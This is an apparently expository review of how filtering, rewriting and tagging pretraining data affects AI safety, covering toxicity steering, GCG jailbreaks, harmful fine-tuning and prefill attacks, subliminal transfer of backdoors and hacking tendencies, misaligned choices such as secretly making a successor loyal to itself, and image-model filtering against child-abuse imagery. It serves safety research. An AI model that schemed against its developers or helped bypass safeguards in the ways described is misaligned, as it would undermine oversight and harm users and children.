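Most people only use a model after post-training, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic training text might make toxicity easier to suppress later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, and they trained each version twice with different random seeds.

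To detoxify the models, the researchers mainly used steering. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between words. During generation, they shifted the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on data that was 10% 4chan posts. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about minorities, many of them hostile. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model is worse at predicting ordinary web text.

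| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean / 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts: clean / 10% toxic | Loss: clean / 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

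The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, as expected, but every treatment left it less toxic than the clean model. When more than 10% of the data was toxic, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's level.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because steering damaged the model trained on 4chan (the 10% model) more than the clean one. Comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. The 10% model has a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, and the clean model has a loss of 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

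Preference tuning gives stronger support. After preference tuning, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% model scored 13.0, with almost the same loss. The benefit was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning. The team also attacked the steered models with GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

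### Whether a cleaner representation explains the result

Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model needs to see enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other concepts. Neural networks often represent a concept, or feature, as a direction in their internal activity. When a network has more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and a change to one feature then disturbs others. The team measures the entanglement of feature $i$ as

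$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

They first trained a toy network that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two features is at least $\sqrt{(N-M)/((N-1)M)}$, which is about 0.43 here. A feature that was rare in the training data started out more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as the team added examples of it.

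They then looked for a similar effect in Olmo-1B. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan posts than in the clean one, and more heads had highly accurate probes. This supports the first half of the explanation, that toxic data improve the model's representation of toxicity.

There is less support for the second half of the explanation, that the better representation makes steering work better. Toxicity detection kept improving up to 25% toxic data, but steering worked best at 10%. Less entanglement should also mean that steering does less damage to other abilities, yet strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10% model and by only 0.28 in the clean one. This difference does not rule the explanation out, because the same steering setting may have shifted activity further in one model than in the other. The result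 for preference tuning doesn't depend on this part of the explanation.

### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful document and change how the document presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. **Filter.** Two classifiers gave each web document a harm score from 0 to 5. The team used the higher of the two scores, to miss as little as possible.
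2. **Rephrase.** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the context and the risks. A page about postcards of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
3. **Teach refusal.** The worst documents, with scores of 4 and 5, became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives a reason. The team also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.
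4. **Tag.** A special marker appeared at random positions in harmful text, about one position in twenty. During generation, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and drops the half that are most likely to lead to the marker.

All versions of the model then went through the same safety post-training, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, as a customer might do with no bad intentions. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model then answered:

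| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rephrased documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With tags and SafeBeam added | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues say the moral lessons helped most, but in their results these lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the tags (11.6). Each step was added to the ones before it, so these figures might change if the order did. When the team introduced the tags only in post-training, the rate was about 30%, so the tags seem to be needed throughout pretraining. Part of the final improvement depends on SafeBeam, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

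Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of data and varied when the rewritten material was introduced. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. With ordinary generation, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe, and those given the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. With SafeBeam, introducing the rewritten material from the start was better. The best schedule therefore depends on whether the developer controls how the model generates text.

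### Knowledge and propensity

These findings seem to conflict with the biology experiments, in which filtered models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. To investigate, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. In one attack, they fine-tuned both models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, they put examples of such answers into the prompt.

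The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better, and on average it was much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking, by contrast, was effective.

They suggest that filtering gives lasting protection against harmful knowledge but not against harmful propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove nearly all of their sources. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on precise facts. The toxicity experiments also suggest that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

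How much an attacker has to teach the model probably matters too. Compliance is a single general habit, and *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which ten harmful examples were enough to restore it in a safety-trained model. A laboratory protocol, by contrast, depends on many separate facts, and the attacker has to supply each one.

The hypothesis fits most of the evidence, but it compares models that differ in more than the kind of text filtered. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training, and were tested on whether they could answer questions correctly. The other models were chatbots with 1.7 billion parameters, and were tested on whether they would comply. A direct test would filter both kinds of text from the same corpus and give the attacker the same budget for each.

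### Text about how AI behaves

Experiments on text about AI are the best evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or turn on people, and a model playing an AI assistant might imitate those systems. Grosse and colleagues had linked a model's refusal to be shut down to a novel about the computer Hal, but only through influence estimates. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training models with and without such text.

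Researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first learned from unfiltered text. For the second, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, which cut about 9% of pretraining documents. The last two learned from unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behave badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

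The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The team wrote synthetic documents for the scenarios in the questions drawn from articles, but not for those drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

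| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed a propensity here, although adding good examples did much more. The gain on textbook questions shows that the model did more than memorise answers to particular scenarios. Random choice would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect a weak preference more than a learned tendency to misbehave. The good examples seem to have taught the model a preference it mostly lacked.

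Much of the effect remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The model trained on text about bad behaviour also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, which is similar to the result of the 4chan experiment.

A developer may not need to repeat all of pretraining to get this benefit. Post-trained models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the good examples had appeared throughout base-model training, and 15.2% when they had appeared only in the last 1%. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four points. This could partly be noise, since the team trained each version only once.

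Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written options, which may not predict what a model does when it can act over many steps. Their method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The effects survived harmless fine-tuning, but this is a weaker test than the hostile fine-tuning in the biology experiments. Filtering can therefore reduce a propensity, but it is doubtful whether the reduction would last against someone trying to reverse it.

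### Harmful answers from harmless facts

The other half of the hypothesis, that filtering durably removes knowledge, fails if a model can infer the missing facts from others. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. Their rules allow the statement that a drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but forbid naming a drug in answer to a request for something that causes heart failure.

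The team removed every forbidden statement from the pretraining data of a small model. The model still learned to reverse harmless facts, for example to answer which drug lowers blood pressure. It refused direct requests for dangerous drugs, but it gave the forbidden answer in 31% of cases when an attacker wrote the first word of its response, and in 43% after harmless fine-tuning. When the team instead rewrote the forbidden statements as warnings, these rates were higher, at 43% and 62%.

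Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. This may help explain the biology results, because that filter removed nearly everything on its subject and left little to infer the rest from. It also suggests a filter that removed only the most dangerous statements would be less durable.

The paper's own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps most of the text and trains the model to check its own output. It splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier adds a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each one. An unsafe verdict also includes the type of harm and ends the document, so the model learns to stop there. The post-training data have the same format. In the invented world, the method lowered the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and the model answered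 75% of safe questions correctly.

The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text with such verdicts. This model recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that learned to give verdicts only in post-training, but its precision was about three points lower. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while an ordinary model and the one from *Safety Pretraining* each complied with more than 75%.

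That 7% depends on a company controlling both fine-tuning and generation. The company mixes about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data and makes every response begin with a verdict. The other models in the comparison also had the extra examples, but they weren't made to begin with a verdict. Without either measure, the rate rose to 79.5%. Safety reflection could be useful in a closed-weight model that customers can fine-tune through a service, but it does little to stop an attacker who has the weights.

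### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

All these methods assume that someone can tell from a document whether it is harmful. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

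1. A prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Another copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

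The preference probably passes to the student through small differences in which numbers the teacher picks. Nief and colleagues cite work that found the effect disappears if training skips the tokens that the teacher and student would have predicted differently. The teacher and student start from the same weights, so a change that makes the student pick numbers as the teacher does can also shift its animal preference.

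The effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student, whose preference for cats, dogs and tigers stayed at or below its original level.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the fine-tuning method. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student named wolves 9% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but only 13% afterwards without the standard opening instructions it had seen in training. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. That may not hold for every model, because Cloud's team also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning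 service, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains models.

Other experiments show that the problem extends beyond lists of numbers and favourite animals. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the teacher wrote faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of better letter counting, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) and a tendency to hack in a task where the model acts as an agent. It also warns that transfer depends on the exact set-up.

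None of this weakens the case for filtering text that people wrote. The risk arises when a developer trains a new model on the output of another with the same starting weights, which is a common way to transfer skills. Reflection, for example, trained a safety teacher from its own pretrained checkpoint and distilled it into Beam. The transfer was intentional, and nothing suggests that an unwanted trait came with it, but a content filter would probably not have detected one.

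A developer can instead record which model produced each synthetic document and test that model for unwanted traits before using its output. Another defence compares several datasets for the same task and suppresses traits that come from only a few of them. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), this stops the trained model from showing those traits, but it can still learn them from any one dataset.

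## Filtering images when a model can combine concepts

In the invented world of drugs and side effects, a language model worked out forbidden answers from harmless statements. Image models do something similar in ordinary use, because people often ask for pictures that nobody has made. The early text-to-image model in *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) could draw a corgi wearing a bow tie and a birthday hat. Researchers call this ability to combine concepts composition. It is much of what makes image generators useful, but it also means that a model may be able to assemble a forbidden picture from permitted ones, even if the developer removed every example of it from the training data.

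### How image models learn to combine concepts

To test composition, researchers have to check that the combination was missing from the training data. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) checked the training captions for a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, but neither described that scene. One only listed them among the crests on a page of an old book.

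*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) tracked a diffusion model as it learned from simple synthetic images. The model first memorised its training examples and later began to combine concepts in ways it had never seen. This ability appeared suddenly because the success rates for the separate concepts multiply. If a model draws each of two concepts correctly 30% of the time, and the two are independent, it gets both right 9% of the time, but at 90% each, it gets both right 81% of the time. So a weak model's failure to combine two concepts is poor evidence that a better model will also fail.

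Variety in the training data also helps a model combine concepts. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), models learned from only some of the possible combinations and had to produce the rest. The number of distinct combinations they had seen mattered more than the number of images. A web-scale corpus contains a huge variety of combinations, so removing one probably does little to stop a model from producing it.

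In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation on unsafe images in general. They trained several versions of the same 1.2-billion-parameter model, each on about eight million captioned images, and varied the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe for reasons such as violence, weapons or nudity. Each version then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

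| Unsafe share of the training images | Unsafe share of the generated images |
|---|---|
| 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 1.2% (the original corpus) | 20.6% |
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 0%, after removing everything that any of four classifiers flagged | 13.6% |

Removing the flagged images from the original corpus therefore cut unsafe output by only about a fifth. Unsafe images that the filter missed can't explain the remaining 16.6%, because a majority vote of the other three classifiers flagged only 1% of the images left in the corpus. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe regardless of the training data.

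Friedrich and colleagues think composition is a likely cause, though they did not test it directly. The text encoder also contributes because it was trained on its own unfiltered data. Replacing it with one that other researchers had trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the figure for the filtered corpus from 16.6% to 9.6%. The classifiers also differ in what they label unsafe, and their estimates for the filtered model's output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

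The share of unsafe training images, which filtering reduces, strongly affected output showing nudity or sexual content but hardly affected output showing hate or self-harm. A model probably needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can combine ordinary people and objects into a humiliating scene.

### Early filters at OpenAI and Stability AI

OpenAI avoided much of the problem in GLIDE by removing a very broad concept, people, from the training data of the model it released. That model was smaller than the full one, which OpenAI kept private, and its training data also excluded some violent images and hate symbols. Testers who tried adversarial prompts never got it to produce a recognisable human.

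Two gaps remained. The released model could still edit a photograph that a user supplied, and it produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery when Nichol and colleagues steered it with a CLIP model trained on unfiltered data. They got images of roughly equal quality by pairing the same CLIP model with another public image generator, so the filtered model added little to what people could already do.

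Few users want an image generator that can't draw people. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI kept images of people in the training data and removed sexual and violent images. It set its classifiers to miss as few of these as possible, reasoning that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of several hundred million images, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

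OpenAI trained two models that differed only in whether their data was filtered. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content, but it was also more biased. Given a prompt for a chief executive, the unfiltered model drew mostly men, and the filtered model drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the web data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might be biased as well.

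It corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. A classifier estimated the probability $q$ that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one, and the image's loss was multiplied by $q/(1-q)$, so an image with $q = 0.8$ counted four times. This brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values. Reweighting can't restore the variety lost with the removed images.

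In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model trained on data filtered with LAION's NSFW classifier. Microsoft, which offers version 2.1 on its cloud service, lists a cut-off of 0.1 on the classifier's score and calls it conservative. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the filter was needed because the model could combine concepts. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Meyer (2022) also reported, in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, that the company felt it had to block either images of children or pornographic ones.

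The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that users had to work harder to generate people, and the company used a looser filter for version 2.1 weeks later. Despite the filtering, Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which Stable Diffusion 2 models still generated sexually explicit images. Mostaque told critics that they could restore such content by fine-tuning the model.

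OpenAI also loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against images of women. OpenAI added narrower filters for material such as graphic sexual imagery and relied more on checks outside the image model.

### The case for keeping children and adult sexual content apart

Mostaque's reasoning is now a formal recommendation in *Safety by Design*, guidance published in 2024 by the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. It advises developers to remove depictions of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues report that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the guidance, which also contains other measures.

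Developers have to remove known CSAM in any case, and LAION-5B contained some. But removing it leaves the lawful pictures that a model could combine into abusive ones. Keeping children and sexual content out of the same training set is meant to prevent this. It also helps with abusive images that are on no hash list, because a filter that removed every image of a child, or all sexual content, would remove those too. The need for some defence is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

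The recommendation can fail if filters miss too many images of children, or if people can easily teach the model what was filtered out. Creţu and colleagues set out to test both possibilities in December 2025. They filtered out images of children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers photographs, drawings and sculptures of children, including images that show only part of a body.

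They also defined concept filtering precisely, which earlier work had not done. Let $D$ be a dataset of captioned images, $C'$ the set of concepts to filter, and $D_{C'}$ the pairs whose image shows at least one of those concepts. The developer trains on $D \setminus D_{C'}$. The defence works if some unwanted concept, which need not be in $C'$, becomes very difficult to generate. The result depends on which concepts the developer filters, how it defines them, how it detects them, and which parts of the model it trains from scratch.

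### Measuring difficulty as a game

To measure "very difficult", Creţu and colleagues borrowed an idea from cryptography, where researchers describe an attack as a game and calculate the attacker's chance of winning. Their game has four steps:

1. The adversary adapts the model, for example by fine-tuning it, or leaves it as it is.
2. The adversary picks a prompt and the random noise from which generation starts.
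3. The model generates an image.
4. A judge decides whether the image shows what the adversary wanted. If it does, the adversary wins.

The judge can apply further conditions, such as image quality or likeness to a particular person. Because no one can try every prompt, the game can only measure how well a given strategy works, not prove that a model is safe.

Let $r$ be the chance of winning with one image. The chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-r)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-r)^n$. The number of queries needed for 95% success is the smallest $n$ for which

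$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

When $r$ is small, this is about $3/r$, by the same arithmetic as the $3/n$ rule for audits.

The adversary's total time is the time to adapt the model plus $n$ times the time to generate and check one image. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might want this total to exceed, for example, 20 years. If each image takes ten seconds, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so $r$ would have to be below roughly one in 21 million. For an open-weight model, adaptation would also have to take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Existing adaptation methods take less than an hour.

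### Finding the children in a dataset

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. Some estimate the age of each face, some use a vision-language model to analyse the picture, and others use only the caption. The researchers tested them on 9,937 labelled pictures, 1,675 of which showed a child. The pictures came from CC3M, a dataset of web images with cleaned-up captions. The table gives the method with the highest recall in each group.

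| What the detector examines | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The false positive rate in the last row is so high partly because the method removes a picture if either the image or the caption suggests a child, and because its caption search matches parts of words, such as the "brat" in "celebration". Almost two-thirds of the pictures it flagged showed no child.

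The other dataset was LAION-Face, a part of LAION-400M in which every picture contains a detected face. The best detector there had a recall of 92.4% but took 7.5 seconds per image. At that speed, checking the two billion images of LAION-2B-en one at a time would take 476 years. The team therefore used the CC3M method on both datasets, although that method's recall on LAION-Face was only 87.3%.

To estimate how many children remained in LAION-Face, two of the researchers labelled 2,000 of its pictures and agreed on 1,985. Of these, 237 showed a child, and the detector missed 30. Scaling up to the 34,325,695 pictures they had downloaded gives

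$$34{,}325{,}695 \times \frac{30}{1{,}985} \approx 519{,}000$$

remaining pictures of children. Because the estimate depends on only 30 misses, chance alone gives it a 95% interval of about 350,000 to 740,000. For the much smaller CC3M, the estimate is about 9,800.

Even a far better detector might leave too many images of children. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) found that text-to-image models needed between 200 and 600 training images to imitate a particular face or art style. LAION-Face contains about 4.1 million images of children, so a filter would need a recall of about 99.985% to leave only 600. The comparison is rough, because "child" is a much broader concept than one person's face, but it suggests that a few extra points of recall would not be enough.

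### What the filtered models could still generate

For each dataset, Creţu and colleagues trained one model on all the images and one on the filtered set. They used the Stable Diffusion design, trained only the denoising network from scratch, and kept the initial weights and other training conditions the same for both models.

The harmless proxy was a child wearing glasses. Glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. In one strategy, the adversary used a large set of hand-written prompts, and in another, a program searched for effective prompts. Recruited raters then scored their confidence that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, on a scale from −3 to 3, and any score of 1 or more counted as a success for the adversary.

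Filtering clearly lowered these scores. With hand-written prompts, it reduced average confidence by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. But an adversary can keep trying, and would still need only a small number of attempts.

For the filtered CC3M model, the reported number was 12. This means that 12 attempts give at least a 95% chance of success and 11 do not, so

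$$(1-r)^{12} \le 0.05 < (1-r)^{11}.$$

Solving each side puts $r$ between $1 - 0.05^{1/12} = 0.221$ and $1 - 0.05^{1/11} = 0.238$. Roughly one image in four or five was a success. The same calculation gives the other rates:

| Filtered model | Prompts | Queries for 95% success | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Hand-written | 12 | 22–24% |
| CC3M | Automated search | 9 | 28–31% |
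| LAION-Face | Hand-written | 9 | 28–31% |
| LAION-Face | Automated search | 7 | 35–39% |

The figures for automated search leave out the images the program generated while searching, so they somewhat understate the effort involved. They are also based on only 100 images per model, so some of the advantage over hand-written prompts could be due to chance. Neither point changes the main finding, since even 12 attempts take only a few minutes.

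The people in the successful pictures looked much older after filtering. With hand-written prompts, raters put their average age at 7.6 for the unfiltered CC3M model and 15.0 for the filtered one. For LAION-Face, the average rose from 7.4 to 15.4. The filter probably missed more older teenagers than young children, because the teenagers are harder to tell from adults.

Because of this shift, some of the successes may be pictures of youthful adults. A 15-year-old is legally a child, but raters can easily mistake a young adult for a 15-year-old, and an image counted as a success even if the rater was only slightly confident. The filter seems to have done more to prevent images of young children than the query counts suggest, although it would offer little protection to teenagers.

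### Fine-tuning and a simulated perfect filter

Most of this protection disappeared when the team fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children. The LAION-Face model then needed no more queries than its unfiltered counterpart, and the CC3M model needed one more. After adjustment for differences in style and quality, the people in the fine-tuned models' pictures still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures.

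People who make abuse images often adapt a model to the appearance of a particular child. The team tested this with photographs of three child actors who became famous after the datasets were collected, again using glasses as the proxy. Filtering did not significantly change whether the images looked like the child or showed a child wearing glasses. The test used only ten pictures per child from each model and five raters from the team, but its result is to be expected when the user supplies the missing content.

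A better detector would not necessarily solve this problem. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that the model could not have seen because it first appeared in November 2022, after the model was made. They tried the name and 20 descriptions of the character, several times each, and never obtained a picture of it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

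The name contains *gatito*, Spanish for "little cat", which might have helped the model, so the team repeated the test with the letters scrambled. When they fine-tuned only the denoising network, the model learned the character but could not reliably add glasses. When they also fine-tuned the text encoder, 85 of 100 images succeeded. The model had combined a concept learned from a few hundred pictures with one from its earlier training.

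This is good evidence that perfect filtering can't stop someone who has the weights and suitable pictures, but weaker evidence about how much effort the real case would take. Stable Diffusion had already learned what cats and cartoon characters look like, and only one researcher judged the results. But a model trained without any images of children would still have been trained on images of adults, so it wouldn't be starting from nothing.

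Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken the effect of filtering an image model's training data. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive pictures that all four of their classifiers had judged safe. In the model trained without unsafe images, the rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the model became better at drawing realistic pictures, including unsafe ones. By contrast, training the filtered biology models on Wikipedia left their scores on dangerous questions unchanged. Those models lacked specific facts that Wikipedia did not supply, whereas an image model may already have the concepts it needs and only have to get better at using them.

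### Damage to playgrounds and pictures of mothers

Filtering out images of children also removes examples of things that often appear with them. Creţu and colleagues generated 50 pictures each for "playground", "woman" and "mother" from every model. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, but the filtered CC3M model did not. This is probably because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so enough empty playgrounds likely remained for the model to learn from.

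Filtered models trained on either dataset drew older-looking mothers. With LAION-Face, pictures of women and mothers also became more stylised, for example more like paintings. In some cases, though, pictures of "mother" were more often recognisable as an adult woman, perhaps because fewer training pictures under that word also contained a child.

False positives caused only some of the problems. When the team trained new models with more precise filters, two of the problems with LAION-Face disappeared, but the CC3M model became worse at drawing playgrounds and drew more stylised mothers. Larger datasets would probably leave enough playgrounds for a model to learn the concept, but they would not correct the distortion in how a typical mother looks, because the filter would still remove some kinds of picture more often than others.

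A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most of these comparisons. The measure compares whole collections of pictures, so it can miss damage to a single concept. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not measurably reduce quality, but they also relied on broad averages and could have missed such damage too. To find out what a filter has damaged, a developer has to test the concepts that tend to appear alongside the removed ones.

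### How well the result applies to the real case

Creţu and colleagues conclude that child filtering gives closed-weight models limited protection and open-weight models none. The conclusion about open-weight models is close to what they measured, apart from the remaining difference in age. But their experiments differ from the real case in ways that could make filtering look more or less effective than it is.

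The proxy probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because glasses are a small addition to a face and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The real harm involves bodies and poses that may be harder for a model to combine with a child's appearance. Some of the 519,000 children that the filter missed must also have been wearing glasses, so the filtered model's training data probably included the exact combination it was supposed to produce without examples. The results therefore reflect both composition and leftover examples. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the real case is more complex, but they can't lawfully test how much more.

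The small scale could have the opposite effect. The models were trained on 2.3 million and 34 million low-resolution images, while commercial models are trained on billions and are much better at combining concepts. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well at that scale, partly because a larger dataset contains more images of children that the filter misses. They point out that the LAION-Face model, which had the larger training set, needed fewer queries than the CC3M model.

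The comparison doesn't show that the number of missed images was the reason, because their share was higher too. The team estimated that children made up about 2% of the filtered LAION-Face dataset and 0.6% of the filtered CC3M. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the share mattered more than the number. When 96,000 unsafe images were placed among one million pictures, 26.2% of the output was unsafe, compared with 20.6% when the same images were among eight million. With the share held at 1.2%, one million and eight million images gave about the same result. If this also holds for pictures of children, a larger dataset would not by itself make a filter with the same recall less effective, although a model that is better at combining concepts still could.

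The experiments also leave half of the recommendation untested. Creţu and colleagues removed images of children and kept images of glasses, which corresponds to keeping adult sexual content. A developer can instead remove the sexual content and keep the images of children, as Stability AI did. This might work better, because nudity and sexual content depended most on training data among the categories Friedrich and colleagues tested. It would also keep playground and family pictures, though OpenAI and Stability AI found that sexual-content filters remove many harmless pictures of people, especially women. Someone with the weights could still fine-tune the model on the missing content, and adult pornography is at least as easy to find as photographs of children.

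## Adding safeguards after training and measuring what they catch

OpenAI could loosen its data filters for DALL·E 3 because it had other safeguards to catch what the model learned as a result. Some of these safeguards change the model's weights after pretraining, while others run alongside the model without changing its weights.

### Why refusal training can be shallow

Refusal training starts with a model that can already answer the harmful request. The developer shows it sample refusals and then rewards it for good responses, often by maximising

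$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $r$ is a grader's score for a response, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a copy of it from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift into producing strange text that scores well.

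The penalty also favours the smallest change that earns the reward. Suppose the original model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 1% of the time, and training raises this to 99%. If nothing after the opening changes, the divergence for that request is

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5,$$

however long the reply is. Changing the probabilities throughout a long answer would add to the penalty at every token. Changing the opening is usually enough, because a model that has just written "I'm sorry, but" will probably continue with a refusal anyway.

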